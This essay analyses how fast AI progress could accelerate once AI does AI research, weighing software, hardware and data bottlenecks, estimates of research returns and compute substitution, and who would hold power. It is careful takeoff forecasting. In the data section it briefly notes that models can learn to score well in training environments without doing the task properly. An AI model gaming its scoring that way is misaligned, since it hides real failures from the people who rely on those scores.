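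These cases assume that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but researchers duplicate one another's work and share limited compute for experiments. If each doubling of the workforce doubles the pace p times, the exponent becomes p(1/r − 1). The threshold stays at r = 1, but the pace changes more slowly on either side of it. Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), use a median p of 0.3, so doubling the workforce raises the pace by only 23%.

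The table shows what this does to ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, when the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last, p = 1 | Time for ten doublings, p = 1 | Each doubling compared with the last, p = 0.3 | Time for ten doublings, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 89% as long | 6.3 months | 97% as long | 8.6 months |
| 1.0 | equally long | 10 months | equally long | 10 months |
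| 0.7 | 35% longer | 53 months | 9% longer | 15 months |

With the lower p, the first thousandfold gain takes nine to fifteen months in all three cases. Whether r is above or below the threshold matters more for what happens after that.

Taken literally, the equations imply that any r above 1 leads to infinite efficiency in a finite time. At r = 1.2 and p = 1, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, attributes this result to treating the feedback as continuous. The feedback actually comes in rounds: an AI system improves the training method, then developers train a new model and put it to work. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. A finite number of rounds with finite gains can't produce infinite efficiency, so the generation time would have to shrink quickly towards zero for efficiency to become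 infinite in a finite time.

Ord thinks this is very unlikely. Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Other rounds of improvement last only seconds, as when an AI agent rewrites the software around its own model, but they improve a small part of the system and would soon stop producing gains. Ord finds it plausible instead that progress would accelerate while AI shortens the generation time from human to machine timescales, continue for a while at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off.

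### The objection from diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such growth would last long enough to matter. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest take longer to catch. An inflation-adjusted billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, held only because companies devoted far more labour and capital to it.

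Eth and Davidson accept that ideas get harder to find. Their r compares this growing difficulty with how much each discovery adds to the workforce. For Moore's law, r was about 5, well above the threshold. Hardware capacity doubled about 21 times in 43 years, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Progress still didn't accelerate, because better chips did little of the research on the next ones. That work needed people and money, which grew at their own pace. But 5 is too high for labour alone because the underlying data, as Chan and colleagues note, count all research spending, including equipment.

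Thorstad's demand for evidence that acceleration would continue is harder to meet. A 1960 model fitted to accelerating population growth predicted an infinite world population by 2026, but growth slowed. An r above 1 today would likewise be weak evidence about r after software has improved a millionfold, and any forecast has to include a guess about how fast r falls.

### Estimates of r for AI software

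To estimate r, researchers divide the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort over the same period. Forethought starts with computer vision, which has the best data. There, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers, by Epoch AI's estimate. Davidson and Houlden then adjust the figure step by step:

- They double it, to 2.8, because more efficient training also makes it possible to train more capable models.
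- They raise it to about 4 for improvements made after pre-training.
- They lower it to about 3 because compute for experiments would no longer grow.
- They lower it to about 1.7 because researchers could no longer collect the easy gains that come with each new scale of hardware.
- They lower it to about 1.2 because returns will probably get worse by 2030.

The estimated range for r is 0.4 to 3.6. If probability is spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 60% chance that r is above 1 when AI takes over the research.

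Each step is a judgement, and some could change the answer on their own. The doubling for capability is a compromise between small machine learning experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. Without this doubling, the same steps give 0.6. To adjust for the lost hardware gains, Davidson and Houlden compare two studies of image recognition. Efficiency doubled every 9 months in Epoch AI's study, but every 16 months in Hernandez and Brown's, which held the level of performance fixed. Comparing the two is a reasonable way to remove gains that depend on scale, but nobody knows whether the same ratio holds for language models.

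Epoch AI's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) also estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. The central values were between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% interval was entirely above 1 only for language models (1.07 to 3.21). Counting a field's papers misses ideas that come from other fields. For example, the Transformer relies on residual connections, shortcuts that carry signals past a layer of the network, which owe a lot to computer vision.

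Ho and Whitfill therefore tried another measure, OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025, and their figures give an r of roughly 1. This leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so the true value may be higher. They also calculate that if research compute stays fixed, all of these estimates should be divided by about three, which puts them below 1. Davidson and Houlden reduce their estimate by only a quarter for the same reason. If they had divided it by three, their central value would be about 0.5.

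Chan and colleagues use the averages from the three fields to calculate that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

That is much steeper than the worked cases, even though the average r is only about 1.4, because the averaged estimates also imply a p of 1.4. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace by 2.6, while economists usually assume the pace would at most double. With the same r and a p of 1, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last, and with Davidson and Houlden's p of 0.3 it would take 94% as long. The calculation leaves out any initial jump from having millions of new researchers, which makes it cautious in that respect.

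These studies all measure training efficiency, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how much compute it takes to run the models. All their data come from years when compute grew quickly, and Chan and colleagues warn that this probably biases r upwards. On the other hand, a more capable researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. As Ho and Whitfill put it, infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world.

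### How big the jump could be

Software could improve very fast for a while even with r below 1, because so many AI systems would start doing research at about the same time. Forethought considers AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour then grows 900-fold, but progress speeds up by much less because experiments still take time and compute. In a survey, five AI researchers gave answers about the overall effect that implied software would improve about 10 times as fast, while their answers about each source of speed-up implied 28 times. A simple economic model gives 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 times with a median of 8, which they consider conservative.

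They also estimated how much software can improve. They suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 FLOP, while a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24, so matching the brain's efficiency would cut the compute needed by a factor of 10,000. Better data and fewer biological constraints might allow another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude of improvement. After allowing for uncertainty in the comparison with the brain, they put the total room for improvement, the least certain number in the model, at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

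They then ran many simulations with random values from these ranges. They assumed that chips stayed constant, nobody paused for safety checks, and r fell steadily to zero as software approached its limit. In about 60% of the runs, at least three years of AI progress at recent rates happened within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years of progress did. In about 40%, three years of progress happened within four months. For comparison, it took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT.

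Much of this acceleration comes from the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently supplied half of all AI progress, so software that improves eight times as fast gives four years of progress in a year, even if the pace never rises again. With their median values, r falls from 1.2 to 1 when software has covered only a sixth of the distance to its limit, and progress then slows. The initial jump plays much the same role as the hardware overhang in Shulman and Sandberg's argument, because both depend on how many AI workers can start at once.

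The jump would be smaller if weaker AI systems had already made the easy improvements. Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which automation arrives gradually, and still found that three years of progress in one year was likely and that ten was possible but unlikely. Their results are far less extreme than some older forecasts. In a model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014, and that Thorstad criticizes, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 18 months and then almost immediately goes to infinity.

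### A missing insight that AI cannot supply

All of this assumes that AI systems can do the research required for progress. If the limit is a shortage of people to test ideas, fix code and run experiments, AI can relieve it gradually as it improves. Acceleration then starts early, within today's methods, and becomes fast if r exceeds 1. But progress may instead depend on an insight that existing AI can't produce. Extra AI labour would then help little, and chips would accumulate until a person had that insight.

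Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects the second of these. He thinks language models will never become superintelligent, however much their developers add to them, and that someone will eventually discover a different, much more efficient kind of learning algorithm. His main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet people with essentially the same brain invented farming and computers. No one has worked out how the brain learns. Byrnes guesses that an AI with a similar algorithm could be trained to human level on roughly one consumer graphics chip. If so, existing chips would be an enormous overhang.

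Byrnes also expects that once such an AI first looks relevant, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of research, spread over at most two years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models automate AI research, puts that work at millions of person-years. In Byrnes's version, takeoff is sharp even if AI never improves itself.

His reason is that language models learn by imitating human text, which gives them useful skills early and makes further progress hard. An AI that learns more like a brain would have to work everything out for itself, so it would overcome the main obstacles before anyone found it useful. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. It took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, and very little more to get it far beyond that level.

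The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has long argued that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are unlikely, because someone would probably have already found a weaker version of such a powerful and profitable method. Byrnes concedes that technologies with great profit potential rarely appear all at once, years after they became possible, though he offers a few counterexamples, such as wheels on suitcases and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He says that a gradual takeoff requires an obstacle that lets an AI do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence despite hundreds of person-years of work. He can't see what that obstacle would be, but this is weak evidence about an algorithm that no one has seen. The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but we can't tell from it how many separate discoveries people would need to reproduce that learning.

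Byrnes's claim that AI won't find the missing idea also looks weaker than when he made it. He expected language models to remain research tools, like search engines. By 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, AI systems working on their own had found better solutions than human experts to one AI safety research problem, and in some situations they predicted more accurately than experts which research ideas would work. Inventing a new way to learn is a vaguer task than either of these, so AI may still be worse at it, but it would be risky to count on that.

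If AI researchers found a new learning algorithm, the two kinds of acceleration would combine. They would find it sooner than people alone could, and millions of AI researchers and a large stock of chips would be ready to use it. Forethought's simulations leave out such a change of method. Davidson and Houlden think that without one, even fully automated research won't fit 30 years of progress into one year.

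## How fast AI progress accelerates when hardware is the limit

A shortage of chips can slow AI progress because researchers may have too little experiment compute to test their ideas, or developers may have too little training compute to benefit from the ideas that work. Even millions of AI researchers couldn't produce more chips quickly, so a software intelligence explosion could stall early. When it stalls depends on how well research labour can substitute for chips.

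### A ceiling on the pace of research

Researchers can make up for a lack of chips by designing better experiments, but eventually every chip is busy with a well-chosen one and extra researchers have to wait. Davidson examines this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He puts it in terms of a formula that economists use for combining two inputs, the constant-elasticity (CES) production function:

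Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, each measured so that its present level is 1. The weight α measures how much compute matters at present. The parameter ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is zero, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^α × L^(1−α), and more labour always raises the pace. When ρ is negative, a fixed supply of compute caps the pace, however much labour is added.

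If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, a negative ρ makes the term L^ρ shrink to zero, and Y approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). With equal weights (α = 0.5), the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32, when ρ = −0.2, and 0.5^(−2), or 4, when ρ = −0.5. Unlimited numbers of perfect researchers would then speed up software progress by a factor of at most 32 in the first case and 4 in the second.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 10× labour | Pace with 1,000× labour | Pace with 1,000,000× labour | Ceiling |
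|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |

Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings from roughly 2 to 100. Epoch AI has used an estimate of about −0.4 for American manufacturing, which gives a ceiling of about 6.

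Davidson treats the weight α as less important than ρ, but α changes the result a lot. With ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 243 if compute's weight is one third and 7.6 if it is two thirds. In a company that minimizes its costs, the weight equals compute's present share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the rest counts as compute, α is about two thirds and the lower ceiling is closer to the truth.

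Even a low ceiling on the pace of research allows an initial burst of progress. If ρ is −0.5, a thousandfold increase in labour still makes software improve almost four times as fast. But once the pace of research can't rise any further, nothing offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. At r = 1.2, which would produce acceleration without a ceiling, each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.78 times as much work as the last, so at the ceiling it also takes 1.78 times as long. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take 34 years at the ceiling, compared with about six months without one.

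That comparison assumes that, without a ceiling, twice as many researchers would work twice as fast. Under Davidson and Houlden's more cautious assumption that they would work only 23% faster, ten doublings take about two years at the ceiling and about nine months without it. The ceiling makes less difference in this case because adding researchers speeds up the work only slightly even without it.

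The CES calculation also leaves out the chips needed to run the AI researchers themselves. If the number of chips is fixed, each chip that runs an AI researcher can't be used for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. More efficient models would ease this conflict, but a company would still have to divide its chips between AI researchers and experiments.

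### What AI companies' spending shows

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu try to measure how well labour replaces compute in AI research, using the fact that chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers. Suppose the price of compute falls by 10% relative to wages. If companies respond by raising their compute per employee by more than 10%, labour and compute are good substitutes. If they raise it by much less, they probably need both in nearly fixed proportions.

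The data cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year. Wages come from financial statements where available, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. Compute prices are the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using.

Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between labour and research compute. At that value, labour substitutes easily for compute, and a fixed supply of compute puts no ceiling on progress. They then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its main training runs. The elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable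 from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions give different results because they measure the price of research differently. Over the decade, companies shifted their spending from staff towards compute. The compute version uses the price of a FLOP, which fell sharply, so companies were buying more of something that had become cheaper, as they would if it could replace labour. The experiment version uses the cost of one near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. On this measure, companies were spending a growing share of their money on something whose price was rising, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

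Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the raw compute version and the experiment version. Allowing for the size of training runs changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input. But the experiment version has weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no record of each company's research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. A later Epoch AI estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, is almost the opposite for that year, with only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute going to final training runs.

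A wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if it stayed constant, because the method uses only changes over time. If the ratio shifted over the decade, both estimates could be wrong. The assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the estimate of −0.10 depends entirely on how staff numbers moved with relative prices, after adjusting for training compute. That is too little evidence to support a claim that labour and experiments are perfect complements.

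Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive and suggest better tests. A company could give its teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare what they achieve. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Why the ceiling may be higher

Without good measurements from AI research, a sceptic has to use estimates of ρ from other industries. Davidson objects that these estimates come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while a software intelligence explosion would multiply labour by many powers of ten. The estimates also mostly measure effects within about a year. Over longer periods ρ seems to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Fast-thinking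 AI researchers might reorganize their work in this way in days or weeks.

The studies also account for the number of workers but not for the possibility of much more capable ones. In one survey, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but smarter researchers might well choose experiments that teach them more per chip.

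He also argues that researchers can run more experiments even when compute stays scarce. If algorithms become twice as efficient, researchers can train twice as many test models of a given capability on the same chips. The CES calculation holds K fixed, but on this view K grows with software efficiency, which raises the ceiling.

A sceptic can object that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Better algorithms don't increase the number of these experiments, because they make the experiments and the training runs more powerful by the same factor. Davidson replies that algorithms have kept improving over the past ten years, even though training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips and so left room for fewer near-frontier experiments. This counts against the strictest version of the objection. But if many of the measured gains came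 from using older ideas at ever larger scale, they are weaker evidence that researchers can keep finding new ideas with few large experiments.

There may also be routes to better AI that need little experiment compute, such as improving the software around an existing model or drawing conclusions from very small runs. Researchers could concentrate on whichever route the shortage slows least. Davidson thinks a maximum speed-up below 10× is implausible and one below 30× is somewhat implausible, because he and the researchers he has talked to can think of many uses for abundant labour. He therefore thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

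He adds that the exact value in this range makes little difference in the early stages. That is true for a tenfold rise in labour, but after a thousandfold rise the pace of progress is 10 times today's at one end of the range and 32 times at the other. Forethought gives odds of 10–40% that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. Such a wide range of odds is sensible, because nobody has observed a research workforce grow a thousandfold while its equipment stayed the same.

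The closest thing to a test comes from Anthropic, where METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress had roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI. Growth in training compute had not sped up. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes this as evidence against the most extreme view, that extra research labour barely helps unless compute growth accelerates too. But a doubling can't rule out a ceiling at several times the present pace. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

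Some of the doubling may also have come from extra research compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Under this formula, doubling labour alone raises the pace of progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more research compute as AI made its staff more productive. After accounting for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's estimate of 80%. If he is right, the same AI systems would have produced a much smaller speed-up with a fixed stock of chips.

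### When training runs stop growing

Even if researchers could find good algorithms with very few experiments, a shortage of training compute could still make those algorithms useless. In the extreme formula from Cunningham and colleagues, C = min(A, T) × T, this happens once algorithmic efficiency A reaches training compute T.

Suppose T stays at 100 while A starts at 10 and triples every year. Capability rises from 1,000 to 3,000 after one year and 9,000 after two. About a month later it reaches 10,000, which is T², and better algorithms can't raise it further. If AI made research ten times as fast, capability would reach the same limit after two and a half months. From then on, the supply of chips determines how fast capability grows. When T doubles, capability can quadruple, because the larger run can also use existing algorithms that the smaller run couldn't.

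Real algorithms are surely less dependent on scale than this. Past algorithms may also have suited large runs only because developers expected their runs to keep growing and had no incentive to look for algorithms that work well in small ones. A long hardware shortage would give them that incentive, but nobody knows how many good algorithms for small runs exist.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale-dependent gains make such an explosion less likely, but he thinks the effect is small. Estimates of r are proportional to the measured growth of algorithmic efficiency, so they are too high if some of that growth came from larger training runs. The size of the error depends on how much compute grew between an algorithm's discovery and the measurement of its benefit.

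He illustrates this with made-up figures for a company that trains a leading model each year:

1. In 2025 it uses 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it uses new algorithms and 3 × 10^25 FLOP.
2. With the 2025 algorithms, matching the 2026 model would have taken 10^26 FLOP. The apparent gain is 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3×.
3. The company then trains a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP.
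4. With the 2025 algorithms, matching this smaller model would have taken 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The gain at constant compute is 2.5×.

Growth rates are logarithmic, and ln 2.5 is about three-quarters of ln 3.3, so the correction lowers r by roughly a quarter. An r of 2 would become 1.5. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2 already includes a larger cut for much the same reason. Lowering it by another quarter would give 0.9, just below the threshold for acceleration, but would count the problem twice.

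The correction is modest because the two models are only a year apart and compute only triples. Davidson guesses that AI companies make such comparisons, perhaps every few months. Published estimates of r use public records spanning many years, during which training compute grew enormously, so his argument gives less reason to trust them. He wants companies to publish the gain at constant compute, which would remove much of the guesswork.

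Even that figure would only describe a year in which the supply of chips was still growing. Researchers may have found the 2026 algorithms partly because they had larger experiments to learn from. After several years at 10^25 FLOP, they might have few ideas left to find that work at that scale. Davidson concedes in his comments on the METR report that progress could be much slower without new scales to explore. A pause in compute growth would therefore probably slow software progress only moderately at first, and more the longer it lasted.

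### Improving the chips and building more of them

If software progress stalls for lack of chips, AI can still help to make better chips or more of them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two further feedback loops. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines that print their circuits). In the chip production loop, AI and robots also do the physical work, from mining raw materials to building and running the factories.

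| Feedback loop | Main delay | Odds that it could accelerate progress by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | years to build new factories | 80% | 10^5 |

Davidson and colleagues put the odds of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together, and at 90% for all three feedback loops. They call these estimates very rough. The estimates also leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles, so the true chances are lower.

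The slower loops are more likely to accelerate because their returns diminish less. For hardware research, r has historically been about 5. It would be lower for labour alone, and lower still near physical limits, but it could fall a long way before reaching 1. Production depends even less on new ideas. Twice as many robots and factories can build about twice as many new ones, so any improvement in the robots' design would make growth accelerate, unless raw materials became scarce faster than miners and engineers could adapt.

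A loop that is likely to accelerate can still be slow if it has a long generation time, Ord's term for how long each round takes. Suppose each round of the software loop doubles effective compute in three months, while each round of the production loop multiplies it by 10 but takes three years. After three years, the software loop has multiplied effective compute by 4,096 and the production loop by 10. Chip production can only drive a fast takeoff once factories take much less time to build.

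Better chip designs could arrive sooner than new factories. Manufacturers can start printing a new design within weeks, but a few improved chips make little difference when developers already own millions of older ones. Davidson and colleagues assumed that the stock of AI chips doubles about once a year, so printing as many new chips as already exist would take a year. At the more recent growth rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, it would take seven months. Developers could shorten the wait by using the new chips for their largest training runs first.

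AI will probably automate these kinds of work in order of their delays, starting with the shortest. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can observe their own staff and generate training data from the work. Chip-making is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to their apprentices, and testing an idea often means running a physical process. Production needs capable robots, and robotics has progressed comparatively slowly. The loops also reinforce each other. New chips allow new algorithms designed for them, so stalled software progress could resume.

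Davidson and colleagues describe two plausible scenarios in which chips limit progress. In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology can't accelerate progress without more factories. Progress starts at about the 2020–2024 rate, when effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year and a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about three years. It then speeds up as AI takes over more of the industry. In the bumpy scenario, software improves very fast until it has gained about a thousandfold, equivalent to one such jump. It then stalls, and people wait for chips.

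Either path could become extremely fast later. Davidson and colleagues note that fruit flies, brains included, can double in number within days, so a very quick expansion of computing hardware seems physically possible. They don't claim that chip factories could match this. A takeoff that starts slowly may reach its fast phase after decades or after only a few years, depending on how much AI shortens construction.

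### Who holds power

A software intelligence explosion would favour whoever already owned the most chips and the best algorithms. Most AI compute and most leading developers are in the United States, so power might end up with one country or even one company. Other countries would have little to withhold from the leader, because it would already have what it needed.

If progress also required better chips, the leader would depend on its suppliers. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control important parts of the semiconductor supply chain. An AI company that needed new ASML machines every year would have to keep the Dutch government's goodwill, and the government could ask for safety measures in return.

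If progress required many more factories, power would spread further, to the owners of mines, building firms and power stations. Davidson and colleagues expect that China and Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia would then play a larger part, because they can expand industry quickly and have fewer rules that slow construction. Authoritarian governments may also find it easier to keep investment high at the expense of consumption. So a hardware limit makes one company less likely to dominate, but it may strengthen governments that are hard to hold to account.

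### A takeoff at the speed of construction

A hardware-limited takeoff would probably begin with a burst of progress, as AI researchers used existing chips better and found improvements that didn't depend on scale. After that, its speed would depend on how fast people and machines could build chip factories, data centres and power supplies. The money for these is also limited. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Three more years of fourfold annual growth would raise annual spending from about $40 billion to more than $2.5 trillion. To keep up such growth for long, AI would have to increase the output of the whole economy or make chips far cheaper.

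Large data centres and new chip factories are hard to hide. A large data centre needs land, permits and a grid connection, and a new chip factory needs machines that very few companies can supply. Governments and rivals could therefore estimate how much compute would come into use, and roughly when. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) treats a software intelligence explosion as faster and harder to govern than one that needs new chips and factories.

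Visible projects are also easier to stop. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. But outsiders would find it much harder to notice a company moving chips it already owns from serving customers to research. Moving those chips could speed up progress for some time before the company had to build anything.

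## How fast AI progress accelerates when data is the limit

A company can have plenty of chips and good algorithms and still lack the data its models need. Some researchers expect a data shortage to lengthen a takeoff by a few months and others by many years, largely because they have different kinds of data in mind.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

Tom Davidson's essay on data for Forethought separates three kinds of shortage, a breakdown he credits to Herbie Bradley, who also writes about AI progress:

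- When quantity is short, a model needs more of what it already has, such as more encyclopedia articles or more coding exercises of the same difficulty.
- When quality is short, it needs better demonstrations of the same skills, such as an expert's worked solution to a hard mathematics problem.
- When coverage is short, a skill is missing from the data. A model may have seen thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of an analyst building one.

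The range of a model's training data can matter more than the amount of compute used to train it. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go, used more training compute than the language model GPT-3, but it could only play Go because it was trained only on Go games. GPT-3 learned from ordinary text and could write essays, translate and produce code. This comparison comes from *Sweatshop data is over*, published by Mechanize, which sells training tasks to AI companies and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the example is fair.

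### What replaced human text

Forecasters first worried about the quantity of data. In 2022, a team at Epoch AI predicted that language models would use up all high-quality public text by 2024. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. They had found that carefully filtered web pages were as useful as books and scientific papers, which made the stock five times larger. Models could also train on the same text several times without much harm, which multiplied the effective stock by another two to five. They estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

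The date depended on how developers used the text. Many train a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. At five times the recommended ratio of text to model size, the stock would last until 2027, and at 100 times, only until 2025. Developers could also do the opposite and train ever larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this could bring gains equivalent to those from up to 100 times more compute before levelling off.

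AI companies instead found other things for their models to learn from. One is synthetic data. A model writes many mathematics problems and solutions, a program checks them, and the next model trains on the correct ones. Companies also pay experts. OpenAI's Project Mercury reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at about $150 an hour, to build financial models as training examples, according to Forethought. Finally, companies build reinforcement learning environments, practice tasks with automatic scoring that a model attempts hundreds or thousands of times. (The model may learn to score well without doing the task properly.)

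Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that by 2026 AI companies were spending billions of dollars a year on outside data. That is far less than the tens of billions they spend on compute, but by some guesses they also use 20% of their compute to generate data themselves. Some kinds of data can't be bought quickly. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for AI developers, told Transformer that the company needs expert hackers to design tasks about attacks on AI systems, and that the supply of such hackers is limited.

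The new data is also much more specific than web text, and models need a great deal of it. Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, or roughly 50,000 to a million or more times as many. People still need less teaching than models after their basic education. Someone who can already program doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, but each new skill for a model takes the work of hundreds of experts.

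Larger models learn more from each example, but size can't close this gap. In the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, model size N and data D reduce the loss L through separate terms. The Chinchilla team estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. With those values, the best division of compute makes the size term 0.82 times as large as the data term (0.28/0.34). An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. It would then need less data by a factor of about 8.5 (1.82^(1/0.28)). Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people must learn in a different way than today's models do.

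### The case that AI has to learn on the job

Even an AI that could do all AI research might be unable to learn most other work inside a data centre. Reed (2026) argues this most fully in *The Goodhart Singularity*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

Reed claims that nobody gets good at most things without practice. AI is unusually good at coding because programmers have put a vast amount of code online, and the code is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions, commentary and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. Reed compares training on such text to teaching a program chess from commentary instead of games. Nobody has an archive of every step founders took to raise money, or diplomats took to negotiate with an armed group. Better sample efficiency wouldn't help, because even a model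 that needs a thousandth as much data needs some record of the work.

An AI system can simulate the missing practice, but it can't check a simulation of something it doesn't understand. Suppose it is training its successor to run restaurants. It can write a restaurant simulator with a score, and train the successor until the score is high. If its ideas about restaurants are wrong, the simulator will be wrong too, and the successor will get better at the simulation without getting better at running real restaurants. High scores can be misleading even in coding. Reed notes that on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

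Reed's other objection is that some of the information doesn't exist yet. For example, millions of potential customers haven't seen a new product, and they will show whether they want it only by buying it or not. He quotes Bradley, who warns against assuming that AI can improve inside an AI company without anything from outside. Reed also credits Bradley with the point that jobs change as AI takes over parts of them, so even good records of the work go out of date.

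Patel adds that being able to check success isn't enough if a model can't attempt the task many times. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), he says AI had been slower to learn to use ordinary websites than to write code, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. He explains that a thousand copies of a model can work on identical copies of a program, but Amazon would block a thousand bots practising at its checkout. Developers can build imitation websites, and AI that codes well will build them cheaply. But no one can rerun an election or a court case repeatedly to find out which decision won it.

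On this view, AI progress accelerates only if companies use AI throughout the economy. AI systems would do real jobs, learn from the results, and pool what they learned, which would make them useful for more jobs. Patel described this on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in 2025 as a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thinks it could begin around the end of 2027. Today's models can't learn on the job well because they need too many examples. The code editor Cursor has a model that learns from users' behaviour, but it learns only which suggested edits people accept, and it uses over 400 million requests a day to do so. One employee's week of work provides far too little data for such methods.

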